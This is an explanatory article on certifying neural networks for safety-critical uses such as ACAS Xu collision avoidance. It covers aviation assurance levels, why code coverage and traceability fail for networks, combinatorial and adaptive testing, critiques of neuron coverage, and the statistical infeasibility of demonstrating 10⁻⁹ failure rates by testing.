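# Certifying safety-critical neural networks: tests, proofs and tolerance of damage

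## What certifying a neural network means

Certification is the procedure by which a public authority decides that a product is safe enough to use. In aviation, according to *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023), it aims to ensure that hardware, software and working processes meet a defined set of requirements, and that failure is very unlikely. The rules for software assume that people write it line by line. For a neural network, programmers write a short piece of arithmetic, and an automatic procedure called training then fills in the thousands or billions of numbers that determine what the arithmetic computes. Most of the difficulty in certifying networks arises because nobody chooses those numbers from a plan.

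### How a network computes, and where its numbers come from

Since 2017, researchers have used a small family of networks from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, as a test case. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) describes a system with seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It returns one of five advisories: clear of conflict, a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, or a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second. The original design looks up the advisory in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, too big for older aircraft computers. The alternative is a set of 45 networks that approximate the table and take up about 3 megabytes, according to *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled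 Systems* (2020). Each network handles one combination of previous advisory and time interval, so it needs only the other five inputs.

These are feedforward networks, meaning that numbers pass through them in one direction, layer by layer. A layer is a row of units. Each unit multiplies the previous layer's values by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and another stored number called a bias, and applies a simple function to the sum. The result is the unit's activation. The ACAS Xu networks use the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) write the activations of layer i as V_i = ReLU(W_i V_(i−1) + B_i), where W_i holds the layer's weights and B_i its biases.

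Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, give an example small enough to do by hand. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of two units each, two outputs and no biases:

- z1 = max(0, x1 + x2) and z2 = max(0, x1 − x2)
- z3 = max(0, z1 + 3·z2) and z4 = max(0, −z1 + 2·z2)
- y1 = z3 and y2 = −2·z3 − z4

For the inputs x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, the first hidden layer gives 3 and 1. In the second, z3 is 6, while the sum for z4 is −1, which ReLU replaces with 0. The outputs are 6 and −12. If each output is the score for a class, the network picks the first class, since most classifiers take the highest score (ACAS Xu takes the lowest). An ACAS Xu network computes its outputs in the same way, but has six hidden layers of 50 units and roughly 13,300 weights and biases.

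Training sets the network's weights from examples. For ACAS Xu, the examples come from the big table, and each one pairs a situation with the score that each advisory should get. The procedure runs the examples through the network, measures the total error with a cost function, calculates how the error would change if each weight moved a little, and moves every weight in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats these steps many times. This method is called gradient descent, and the calculation of the changes is called backpropagation. Training reduces the error over the examples as a whole, but it doesn't guarantee a correct answer in any particular situation.

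Zhang and Li (2019) point out in *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* that if a network is trained only during development, its weights stay fixed afterwards and it behaves deterministically, so the same input always gives the same output. The doubt about a finished network is therefore mainly about inputs that nobody has tried, rather than chance inside the network.

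### Verification, validation and the figure of 10⁻⁹

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft in the United States. Its *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular on how to show that aircraft systems are safe, distinguishes validation from verification. Validation checks that the requirements are complete and correct, and verification checks that the design meets them.

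Collision-avoidance networks illustrate the difference between verification and validation. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) uses simplified open-source relatives of ACAS Xu and treats the lookup table as the specification. Verification then means comparing the network with the table. Even perfect agreement would not show that an aircraft following the table avoids other aircraft, because the table itself could be bad. Checking that is the job of validation.

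Certification is the authority's judgement on all of this evidence. Researchers also use the word more narrowly, as Kwiatkowska and Zhang do for provable guarantees about a network's individual decisions. An applicant may include such a proof in the file submitted to the authority, but the proof does not amount to approval.

The amount of evidence the authority requires depends on what could go wrong. The FAA sorts failures by severity and sets an allowed probability for each class. DO-178C, the main standard for aviation software, has matching assurance levels from A to E. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) lists these levels alongside the FAA's classes.

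| Level | Failure class | Typical effect | Allowed average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | On the order of 10⁻⁹ or less |
| B | Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injury to a few people | On the order of 10⁻⁷ or less |
| C | Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | On the order of 10⁻⁵ or less |
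| D | Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; some discomfort | On the order of 10⁻³ or less |
| E | No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit |

One failure in 10⁹ hours is one in about 114,000 years of continuous flight. The FAA traces the figure to the 1960s, when the British authority, working on Concorde, put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. This gave a limit of one per ten million hours for accidents caused by system faults. Checking all of an aircraft's hazards against this combined limit was impractical, so the authority assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, 10⁻⁷ divided by 100, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

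The target applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, and the number of such conditions, one hundred, was an assumption. The FAA says that these probability figures are not accident-rate goals, and that a calculation meeting 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen. No single failure may lead to catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability.

The FAA distinguishes a failure, in which a part stops working as intended, from an error, such as a mistake in the requirements, design or implementation. Engineers can estimate failure rates for pumps and processors from experience, but software, including neural networks, doesn't wear out, and its problems are errors. Exhaustive testing can find the errors in simple systems but not in complex ones. For complex systems the FAA instead accepts "development assurance", meaning planned and systematic work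 that gives adequate confidence that the developers have found and corrected their errors. The more severe the possible consequences, the more rigorous that work must be. Rapita Systems, a company that sells software-testing tools, counts 62 objectives at level C and 71 at the stricter level A. The number that require independent checking rises more sharply, from 8 to 33.

A weight that training has set badly is an error in the FAA's sense, whereas a good weight that changes because a stray particle flips one of its bits looks much more like a failure. Anyone judging a network has to consider both, and evidence about one is of little use in assessing the other.

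Other industries have comparable schemes. Zhang and Li cite IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, which defines four "safety integrity levels". They also cite ISO 26262, a standard for road vehicles, which requires a written argument, backed by evidence, that the safety requirements are complete and satisfied.

### Why the usual software evidence fails

EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, the European regulator's guidance on the standard, describes DO-178C in terms of objectives, activities that meet them, and evidence that the objectives have been met. Much of that evidence links requirements, code and tests. Suppose a programmer wrote collision-avoidance logic by hand. A written requirement might call for a strong turn whenever the intruder is within some distance and closing. The programmer writes an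 "if" statement that does this, and a record links the statement to the requirement. A tester writes a test from the requirement, and a tool reports which parts of the code ran during the tests. Any part that did not run points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or code that should not be there.

The first link in the chain, the written requirement, is weaker for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer observe in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the intended behaviour of a learned system comes from its training rather than from "shall" statements. ACAS Xu is an exception, because its table gives the desired answer at every point of a grid. A network that reads runway signs through a camera has no such table. "Identify the sign" is a good top-level requirement, but no one can refine it into rules about pixels, which is why people use a network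 for the task.

Dmitriev and colleagues suggest getting round this by letting the trained network itself count as the detailed requirements. Turning it into code is then easy. But reviewers, who can't read these requirements, would have to confirm that they are accurate and consistent.

Traceability is harder to achieve. Under DO-178, every line of code must trace to a requirement and every requirement to code, as *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* (2023) explains. A network's code would pass, since it consists of multiplications and additions that carry out the formula above. But the network's behaviour depends on its weights, and there is normally no single number among the 13,300 that makes the aircraft turn left when the intruder comes from the right, because networks tend to spread each item over many units (a distributed representation). Dmitriev and colleagues regard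 tracing weights to functions as practically impossible. They also reject classifying the weights as configuration data to avoid this problem, because DO-178C would then require verification of all the behaviour that results from that data.

Their own solution works only low on the scale. The objectives for detailed requirements do not apply at level D, so the missing trace does not matter there, and they conclude that a network developed their way can meet every level D objective. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) reports an attempt one step up, at level C, where those objectives do apply and the traceability problem returns.

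The last link is structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests have run. Its simplest form counts statements. Stricter forms count the outcomes of each decision, or check that each condition inside a decision can change the result by itself. These measures suit programs with many branches, where rare situations trigger code that ordinary tests never run. A network has almost no branches, so every input goes through the same multiplications in the same order. Even if a programmer writes ReLU as an "if" statement, one input will usually exercise both outcomes, since some units receive positive sums and others negative ones.

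Bezzecchi and colleagues write that "100% coverage can be obtained with a single test case." Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) had already found in *DeepXplore* that one randomly picked input achieved full code coverage on most of the networks they tested, while fewer than 10% of the units produced an activation above the chosen threshold. An applicant could therefore honestly meet the coverage objective with one test, and the authority would learn next to nothing. *Runway Sign Classifier* omits the coverage measurement for the network's code on the ground that it is not representative. Any unintended behaviour in a network lies in its numerical parameters, and a tool that tracks which lines of code run can't detect it. As planned, the first aviation standard for machine learning goes no further than levels C and D.

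### Three questions about the same network

Without those tools, an assessor has to study what the network does. This involves three questions that are easy to mistake for one another: whether the intact network is right, whether it stays right when its input changes slightly, and whether it stays right when its weights or computations are damaged. The literature uses the word "robustness" for both of the last two, which makes them easier to confuse.

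An intact ACAS Xu network should always give "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away. Katz and colleagues proved that their prototype networks do so for every input in the region they specified, not just for a sample. Matching the full lookup table is a more demanding standard. In the best designs that Christensen and colleagues tried, the networks matched at least 97% of the table's data. A wrong advisory could steer an aircraft towards the intruder, so they store the correct answer for every mismatch in a small extra table. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, drop the network altogether and compress the original table without any loss. This is a strong case against using a network where a complete table exists, but it doesn't apply to a camera system, which has no table to compress.

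Input robustness means that the output remains acceptable when the input is slightly wrong, such as when a sensor reports the intruder as slightly nearer than it is. Kwiatkowska and Zhang define it around a single input x with correct answer y, requiring the network's top-scoring answer to be y for every x′ within a distance ε of x. Katz and colleagues proved a property of this type for certain inputs to the ACAS Xu networks, where small changes to the input left the advisory unchanged. An unchanged advisory can still be wrong, since a network that answered "clear of conflict" to every input would never change its advisory but could let aircraft collide. A correct network also has to change its advisory somewhere, and near the inputs where it changes, a tiny change in the input should change the output.

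Damage changes the network itself, while the input stays the same. Memory stores each weight as bits, and a particle strike can flip one of them (a "soft error"), as can an attacker. *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an 8-bit weight that changes from 85 to −43 when its sign bit is flipped. Damage tolerance means that the network's outputs remain acceptable despite such changes.

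Zhang and colleagues retrained the 45 ACAS Xu networks, stored them with 8-bit weights, and picked out 55 cases in which they could prove that an intact network had a given safety property. They then ran three checks on each case, allowing up to one, two or four flipped bits in any single weight or bias. On average, flips in 98.0% to 99.9% of the weights and biases, depending on the property, were provably harmless. Yet in 133 of the 165 checks, corrupting at least one weight or bias could break the proven property. Only 14 checks proved that the property survived any allowed flips, and the other 18 ran out of time.

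Tolerance of damage also does not show that a network's advisories are correct. A network trained on a faulty table may keep giving the same faulty advisories after it loses a weight, and it will then pass a test that compares it only with the undamaged network.

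## Setting requirements and designing the tests

A tester who wants to check whether an undamaged network gives the right answers needs a written description of the conditions in which it has to work, which engineers call the operational design domain, and of what it should do in them. Both descriptions can be short and exact for a controller with a few numerical inputs. But nobody can fully write down what a network that processes camera images should do, so the tests have to make up for some of what the description leaves out.

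### From a requirement to a checkable property

An operational design domain (ODD) can be written as a list of factors, each with a range. In *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) do this for VerticalCAS and divide each range into intervals, or bins. VerticalCAS avoids collisions by changing an aircraft's vertical motion, whereas ACAS Xu turns the aircraft.

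| Factor | Range | Bins |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder's altitude relative to own aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 |
| Own vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 |
| Intruder's vertical rate | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 |
| Previous advisory | Nine possible advisories | 9 |

A property is a requirement written as a condition on the network's inputs and a condition on its outputs. Cofer (2023) gives an example from a Boeing collision-avoidance network, which must turn its own aircraft away from the intruder whenever the two aircraft fly in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart. Each term in this property corresponds to a numerical input or output, so a program can check any single case. A later section describes programs that try to prove all cases at once. The analysis of the Boeing network confirmed this property, but it also found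 that the network, contrary to what was intended, did not turn away from an oncoming intruder at the minimum distance.

The output half of the requirement "recognise a pedestrian" is easy to write: the network must report a pedestrian. The input half would have to specify which arrays of pixel values show one, including people in wheelchairs and people half hidden by a van, but excluding people on posters. As with the runway signs, no one can reduce this to rules about pixels. In *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues (2018) think that characterising what such a network does is in some ways as hard as characterising its training data, which for AlexNet, a well-known image classifier, is 1.2 million images.

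Testers use partial substitutes for a full specification. One is a set of hand-labelled images, which defines the right answer only for those images. Another is a relation between outputs, such as the rule that dimming a picture should not change the answer. That rule checks only input robustness.

Tuncali and colleagues apply the requirement to the whole car. In their simulation, whenever the car is moving, no object in its path may come closer than a set distance, and the car may not touch anything. The simulator has exact positions for every object, so each run gets a score that is positive if the car meets the requirement, negative if it breaks it, and close to zero for a near miss. This properly specifies the car's behavior but not the network's, so a run can pass even when the network makes a mistake. In one passing run, the network failed to detect a white vehicle ahead, but the car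 happened to steer around it.

### How much of the domain the tests reach

EASA's guidance calls for "coverage of the whole ODD [operational design domain] by the test data set" with the necessary completeness, but gives no method for demonstrating it. Stefani and colleagues propose a procedure based on the bins in the table above. A cell combines one bin from each factor and counts as covered when at least one executed scenario falls inside it. The five factors give 100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9 = 55,296,000 cells.

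The procedure can begin by merging related factors, such as the type and intensity of rain, though VerticalCAS has too few factors to need this step. The next step is to work out which factors depend on each other, and whether each dependence follows from physics or must be estimated from data. Physical dependences then justify removing cells that cannot matter.

For VerticalCAS, the study first assumed that the intruder flies level and treated all previous advisories as one. This left 192,000 cells. Two physical arguments then reduced the number further. An aircraft that climbs or descends at no more than 3,200 feet per minute can close a gap of about 53 feet each second, and the study counts a vertical gap of 100 feet as a near collision. With τ seconds left, only relative altitudes up to

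h_max(τ) = min(1,500, 100 + 53.3·τ) feet

can still lead to a conflict. With 6 seconds left the limit is 420 feet, and from about 26 seconds upwards it no longer excludes anything. The study also dropped encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically. That left 76,416 cells, a reduction of 60.2%.

Stefani and colleagues then compared these cells with 1.97 million rows of data from their earlier simulations. The data covered 2,001 cells, or 2.62%, and left 74,415 uncovered. Their program lists the uncovered cells so that engineers can turn each one into a new scenario. The low coverage is unsurprising because the earlier simulations had not aimed for it, but the amount of waste is striking. The data occupied 6,455 cells before the team excluded some on physical grounds, so more than two thirds of the occupied cells describe encounters that the team considers irrelevant.

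The study says that its 60% reduction keeps every safety-relevant combination. This is convincing for the altitude limit as long as the intruder flies level. If the intruder can also climb or descend at 3,200 feet per minute, the gap can close twice as fast, and the limit stops excluding anything after about 13 seconds. Dropping the diverging encounters is harder to defend. This is safe only if the aircraft keep diverging, and the network's own advisories could reverse their motion. An advisory telling a pilot who was safely descending to climb back towards the intruder would fall in a cell that nobody had to test.

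Merging the previous advisories removed far more cells than the physics did, but it can leave networks untested. In ACAS Xu, the previous advisory helps select which of the 45 networks runs, so merging them there could give full coverage after tests of only nine networks. Stefani and colleagues also point out that a covered cell shows only that someone ran a scenario there, not that the network gave the right advisory.

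### Designed experiments

A simulator could work through 76,416 cells, but a car's camera has to cope with many more conditions, and each one multiplies the number of combinations. Statisticians developed designed experiments to learn as much as possible from a limited number of runs. In these experiments, a condition that the tester varies is called a factor, and the values chosen for it are its levels.

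A full factorial design is the only design here that runs every combination of the chosen levels. With k factors at v levels each, that takes v^k tests. It is often the best choice for four or five factors, but twenty factors at three levels would need about 3.5 billion tests.

A fractional factorial design runs a balanced part of the full set of test combinations, commonly chosen with an orthogonal array. *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (Tzanakis, 2017) defines an orthogonal array as a table in which, for any t columns, every combination of values appears equally often. Because the other factors' levels are spread evenly across each level of a given factor, a tester can average the results at each level and compare the averages fairly, for example to measure how much fog lowers accuracy. In a small fraction, however, the effect of one factor gets mixed up with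 the joint effect of others.

A covering array relaxes the balance. Every combination of values of any t factors must appear at least once, but some may appear more often than others. This makes it easier to handle factors with different numbers of levels, or combinations that cannot occur. A covering array suits a tester who wants to trigger failures rather than measure effects. If t and the number of levels stay the same, the number of rows needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of factors.

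Suppose that a pedestrian detector has four factors at three levels each: light, weather, the state of the lens, and the colour of the pedestrian's clothes. A full factorial needs 3⁴ = 81 tests. Any two factors have 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of values, so covering all pairs needs at least nine tests, and nine are enough:

| Test | Light | Weather | Lens | Clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Clear | Clean | White |
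| 2 | Day | Rain | Specks | Black |
| 3 | Day | Fog | Smeared | Grey |
| 4 | Dusk | Clear | Specks | Grey |
| 5 | Dusk | Rain | Smeared | White |
| 6 | Dusk | Fog | Clean | Black |
| 7 | Night | Clear | Smeared | Black |
| 8 | Night | Rain | Clean | Grey |
| 9 | Night | Fog | Specks | White |

In any two columns, each of the nine possible pairs appears exactly once. If the detector always fails in fog with a smeared lens, test 3 will reveal it.

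The array contains only 9 of the 27 (3 × 3 × 3) combinations of light, weather and clothes. Each test contains one combination, and none is repeated, because each pair of values occurs in only one test. The count is the same for any other three factors. A detector that fails only at night, in rain, with black clothes would pass all nine tests, because night and rain occur together only in test 8, where the clothes are grey. If a failure needs three particular values, and every combination is equally likely to be the faulty one, the array misses it two times in three. Covering all combinations of three values for these four factors takes 27 tests.

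A failure in one of the nine tests is also hard to interpret. Test 8 contains six pairs of values, and any of them could be responsible, as could a single value or a larger combination. Nine results are just enough to estimate an overall average and the separate effects of four factors, so they can't also be used to estimate interactions. The array is good for a first search, but further tests then have to isolate the cause of a failure.

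The savings become large as factors are added. Tuncali and colleagues varied 16 factors in their driving simulation, including the colours and models of parked cars, a jaywalker's clothes and speed, and fog. The factors could be combined in about 31 billion ways, but 47 tests covered all 2,562 pairs of values.

Numerical factors such as distance or brightness have no natural levels, and a space-filling sample avoids having to choose them. The best-known kind is the Latin hypercube. To place 100 tests, the tester divides each factor's range into 100 equal strips and arranges the tests so that every strip contains exactly one, which is possible for any number of factors. This works well when the network's performance changes gradually, but a small failure region can still fall between the points. Stefani and colleagues object that such sampling does not give the exhaustive guarantee that EASA's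 wording implies.

### Searching for the boundary of failure

All of these designs fix the tests in advance, whereas an adaptive method uses the results so far to choose the next test. After the 47 array tests, Tuncali and colleagues ran 153 further simulations on the most promising cases, adjusting the positions and the pedestrian's speed to bring the score close to zero. They were looking for near misses and low-speed collisions because ordinary crashes were easy to find with their simple controller. Over 20 trials of 200 simulations each, the array followed by a guided search came closest to zero on average, the array followed by random variation came second, and purely random testing came last.

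NASA's SYSAI takes the idea further. *Statistical learning framework for safety and failure analysis*, by He, Yu and colleagues, applies SYSAI to a network that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a runway in a flight simulator. The network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the line and its heading error, and a simple controller steers.

SYSAI starts by fitting a surrogate model, a quick statistical approximation of how the real system responds to each condition, to some test results. It then scores untried conditions by how much testing them would improve the model, favoring those near the predicted boundary between safe and unsafe runs. The simulator runs the chosen tests, SYSAI updates the model, and the cycle repeats. The tests concentrate near the boundary, where a small change in conditions determines whether a run is safe, and relatively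 few go to regions that are clearly safe or clearly unsafe.

In one experiment, He and colleagues varied the camera's brightness and contrast. The range of settings that gave good performance had a curved boundary, so separate limits on brightness and contrast would describe it badly. In most of the failed runs, the aircraft veered left and eventually ran off the runway. In another experiment, they placed a black square, 10 pixels wide, on the image to imitate dirt on the lens. The square made little difference in most positions, but near the horizon and the front wheel it could greatly worsen the steering.

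Time of day gave the most instructive result. The network had learned from images taken at 9 in the morning, and its success rate stayed high until about 1 in the afternoon, then dropped sharply because the wing began to cast a shadow on the runway. A tester might easily leave the wing's shadow off a list of factors. The experiment exposed the problem because time of day was on the list, and changing it changed the shadow. Neither an adaptive nor a fixed design can vary a condition unless the list includes that condition or something that changes it.

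Adaptive search is the best choice when each test takes substantial resources and the goal is to find where the system stops working. However, it relies on the surrogate model, so it may run few tests in an isolated failure region far from any boundary the model predicts. Because the search is designed to find failures, the share of tests that fail does not directly measure how often the system will fail in service.

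### Whether a few factors explain a network's failures

The case for covering pairs or triples rests on experience with ordinary software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) report that testing all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws in 109 medical device recalls, and that the most complex failure needed four conditions. In early versions of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none needed more than six. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US standards institute NIST, gives the typical example of a fault that appears only when altitude is 0 and volume is below 2.2.

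Such a fault is in code that runs only when two conditions hold, and programmers rarely write "if" statements with many more conditions than that. A network instead adds up many small contributions, so in principle a little fog, a little dirt and slightly dark clothes can together push a sum past the point where the answer changes, even if no two of them would. The software fault also appears every time its conditions hold, whereas the detector may fail on only some of the countless possible images that fit "night, rain, clean lens, grey clothes". Each row therefore needs more than one image.

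In *TESTIFAI*, Arif, Botoeva and Hartung (2026) tested how well results for one or two disturbances predict the effect of three or four. They used four vision networks and one language network, each with its own set of disturbances, such as blur, contrast or typing errors. Three disturbances at six strengths each, including zero, give 216 combinations. One has no disturbance, 15 have one, 75 have two and 125 have all three.

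If disturbances acted independently, a network's accuracy under several at once would be the product of its accuracies under each. A network that is right on 90%, 80% and 70% of inputs under three separate disturbances would be right on 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 50.4% under all three together. Disturbances often aren't independent, so Arif and colleagues trained a random forest, a standard method that averages many decision trees, on the 91 simpler combinations and used it to predict accuracy under the other 125.

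The predictions were fairly accurate. More than 90% of the errors were within 10 percentage points, although that figure includes the 91 combinations used for training. Where all three disturbances were strong, a region not in the forest's training data, the error in predicted average accuracy was at most about 11 points on any of the five tasks. The method saved roughly 60 to 80% of the computation. Arif and colleagues warn that its predictions can be wrong when three disturbances interact in a way that tests of pairs do not reveal, and suggest running some three-way tests if a tester suspects this.

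So average accuracy under several disturbances follows largely from tests of one and two. But averages are not what an assessor most needs, and *M³-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) shows how much they can hide. Wan and Wang tested four vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on 1,500 questions, disturbing the images, the wording or both. They used five kinds of disturbance at four strengths for images and the same number for wording, making 40 single tests and 400 joint tests per question. In one case, a model still gave the correct answer, "black", when the image was slightly blurred or the question contained some misread characters, but it answered "brown" when both disturbances were present.

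For the two Qwen models in the study, among questions that had passed every test of a single disturbance, fewer than 0.6% of the joint tests failed, but 26 to 29% of the questions failed at least one. Testing only the strongest disturbances also missed failures, as 11 to 14% of the questions that passed those tests too still failed at some milder combination. When Wan and Wang repeated the failed tests, about 90% failed again, so chance variation explains few of the failures. The models are small by current standards, with 2.7 to 8 billion weights, and the percentages may not carry over to larger ones.

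Wan and Wang also tried covering arrays. They treated the kind and strength of each disturbance as separate factors, which gave four factors, and built arrays of 25 tests that covered every pair of values. The arrays found only 53 to 57% of the vulnerable questions. Starting with the strongest combinations found 65 to 68% with the same number of tests, and an order based on where other models had failed found about 80%.

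Whether this breaks the rule that a few factors explain most failures depends on how one counts the factors. Every joint test combines one change to the image with one change to the question, so each failure involves only two changes. But if each change counts as a single factor with 20 versions, covering all pairs means running all 400 tests, so the array saves nothing. Splitting the two changes into four factors makes the array small, but a failure may then need particular values of all four. In ordinary software, the program's own inputs and settings largely determine the factors. For a vision or language network, the tester invents them, so a covering array is only as reliable as the tester's choice of factors. The evidence supports using arrays to organise a search, but not treating a passed array as nearly exhaustive, as one might for a browser.

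### Neuron coverage and its critics

Since the choice of input factors is so uncertain, some researchers have tried to measure test quality from inside the network. Pei and colleagues proposed neuron coverage in *DeepXplore* as a replacement for code coverage. It is the share of units whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test:

coverage = (units that exceed the threshold at least once) / (all units)

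Unlike code coverage, this figure varies with the network and the tests. The 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, reached 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% on three networks. The reasoning behind such measures, set out in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), is that tests should produce activations that ordinary inputs rarely produce, because these are more likely to accompany errors on unusual inputs.

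This argument is weak because tests with higher coverage mostly do not find more faults. *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) compared several coverage measures with the number of faults that test sets revealed, and found that significant correlations were rare. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) found a weak negative relation between neuron coverage and one standard measure of input robustness, and no relation with another.

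More elaborate coverage measures have not done better. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) examined one modelled on the strictest form of code coverage, using 200 test sets of 1,000 images each. Coverage had a correlation of −0.54 with the share of adversarial inputs (inputs altered on purpose to cause errors) in a set, so a tester who picked the set with the highest coverage would tend to get fewer of them.

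Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, extended the question to transformers, the type of network behind large language models. Inputs that caused errors raised coverage by only 0.32% more than inputs with harmless random noise. The coverage measures respond to novel inputs, whether or not those inputs cause mistakes. This fits with distributed representation, since pushing a single unit past a threshold does not usually exercise an identifiable function the way running a line of code does.

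Two findings favour coverage. Ren and colleagues found that it tracked the variety of a test set reasonably well, in 26 of 33 configurations by one standard and 30 by another. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, compared coverage-driven testing with gradient-based attacks, which use the network's own error calculation to find bad inputs. The attacks were better at uncovering defects overall, but coverage-driven testing uncovered some that retraining on the attacks did not repair. Coverage can therefore help to generate different tests, but reaching a coverage target is a poor reason to stop testing.

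In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) point out a more basic problem with NLC, a newer measure based on how activations within a layer vary together. Its score can depend on the order of the tests, and it is not monotonic, so adding a test can lower it. An applicant could not sensibly include such a score in a certification file.

NIST considers structural measures "terribly inadequate" for many of the problems of autonomous systems and favours measuring the input space. *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) does this by counting combinations of features in realistic inputs only. There is better evidence that input coverage predicts errors than that neuron coverage does, but it depends heavily on the features used. In *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*,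 Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022) trained a network on upright digits and tested it on rotated ones. When the digits were rotated by 45 degrees, the network correctly classified 49% of images whose pairs of features had all occurred in training, and 18% of images with at least one new pair.

They present this as a rebuttal of the critics of coverage, but those critics were writing about coverage of a network's units, whereas this result concerns coverage of its inputs. The result also relied on one feature that a second network had learned from the images. In early trials without it, the correlation between coverage and error disappeared. Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, later used learned features on six other datasets. The best of three learning methods separated right answers from wrong ones more clearly than the original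 features did in 10 of 18 comparisons. It made no significant difference in five and did worse in three, all three on the same dataset of rice grains.

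## How far test results can bound the failure rate

Coverage helps a tester choose varied tests, but an assessor also wants to know how often the system will fail in service. Statisticians estimate this rate from a random sample of real use.

### Counting tests without a failure

Let p be the probability that a system fails on one randomly drawn test. It passes that test with probability 1 − p, and passes n independent tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. A tester who wants to claim that the failure probability is at most p chooses a small number a. The tester then runs enough tests that a system failing with probability p would have no more than an a chance of passing them all:

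(1 − p)^n ≤ a

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − p), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(a) / ln(1 − p)

The quantity 1 − a is the confidence. For 95% confidence, ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, so the tester needs roughly 3/p tests with no failure. Claiming a failure rate of at most 10⁻³ takes 2,995 such tests. If one test fails, the total number of tests needed rises to about 4.7/p.

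"95% confidence" in a claimed failure rate means that a system with a higher failure rate than claimed would pass all the tests at most 5% of the time. The probability that the claim is true need not be 95%, because it also depends on how plausible the claim was before testing.

For a system that runs continuously, the formula works with hours in place of tests. Applied to the FAA's limits for each class of failure, it gives these figures:

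| Failure class | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | One copy, running nonstop | 1,000 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 125 days | 3 hours |
| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12.5 days |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

Testing is practical for the first two classes, conceivable for the third if the developer can run a thousand copies, and infeasible for the last.

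### Why testing alone cannot reach 10⁻⁹

Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, turned this arithmetic into a general argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Littlewood and Strigini did the same in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Both papers were about software that people write, but the argument applies equally to a trained network. It runs roughly as follows.

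1. Some systems really do need such a low failure rate. At 10⁻⁹ per hour, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about one chance in ten of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.
2. The failures in question come from faults in the design. An engineer can make a beam stronger than its expected load requires, but software has no comparable measure of stress. It can work on one input and fail on a very similar one, so the evidence has to come largely from watching it run.
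3. A clean record supports predictions only about as long as itself. For an assessor with no prior opinion, the probability that a system with t₀ failure-free hours behind it will survive another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). This is one half when t equals t₀, so even odds of surviving a billion hours require a billion hours of testing.
4. Nobody can test for that long. If a system fails on one ten-hour flight in a billion, a single copy would run for 1.14 million years on average before its first failure, and 10,000 copies would still take 114 years.
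5. The known shortcuts do not close the gap.

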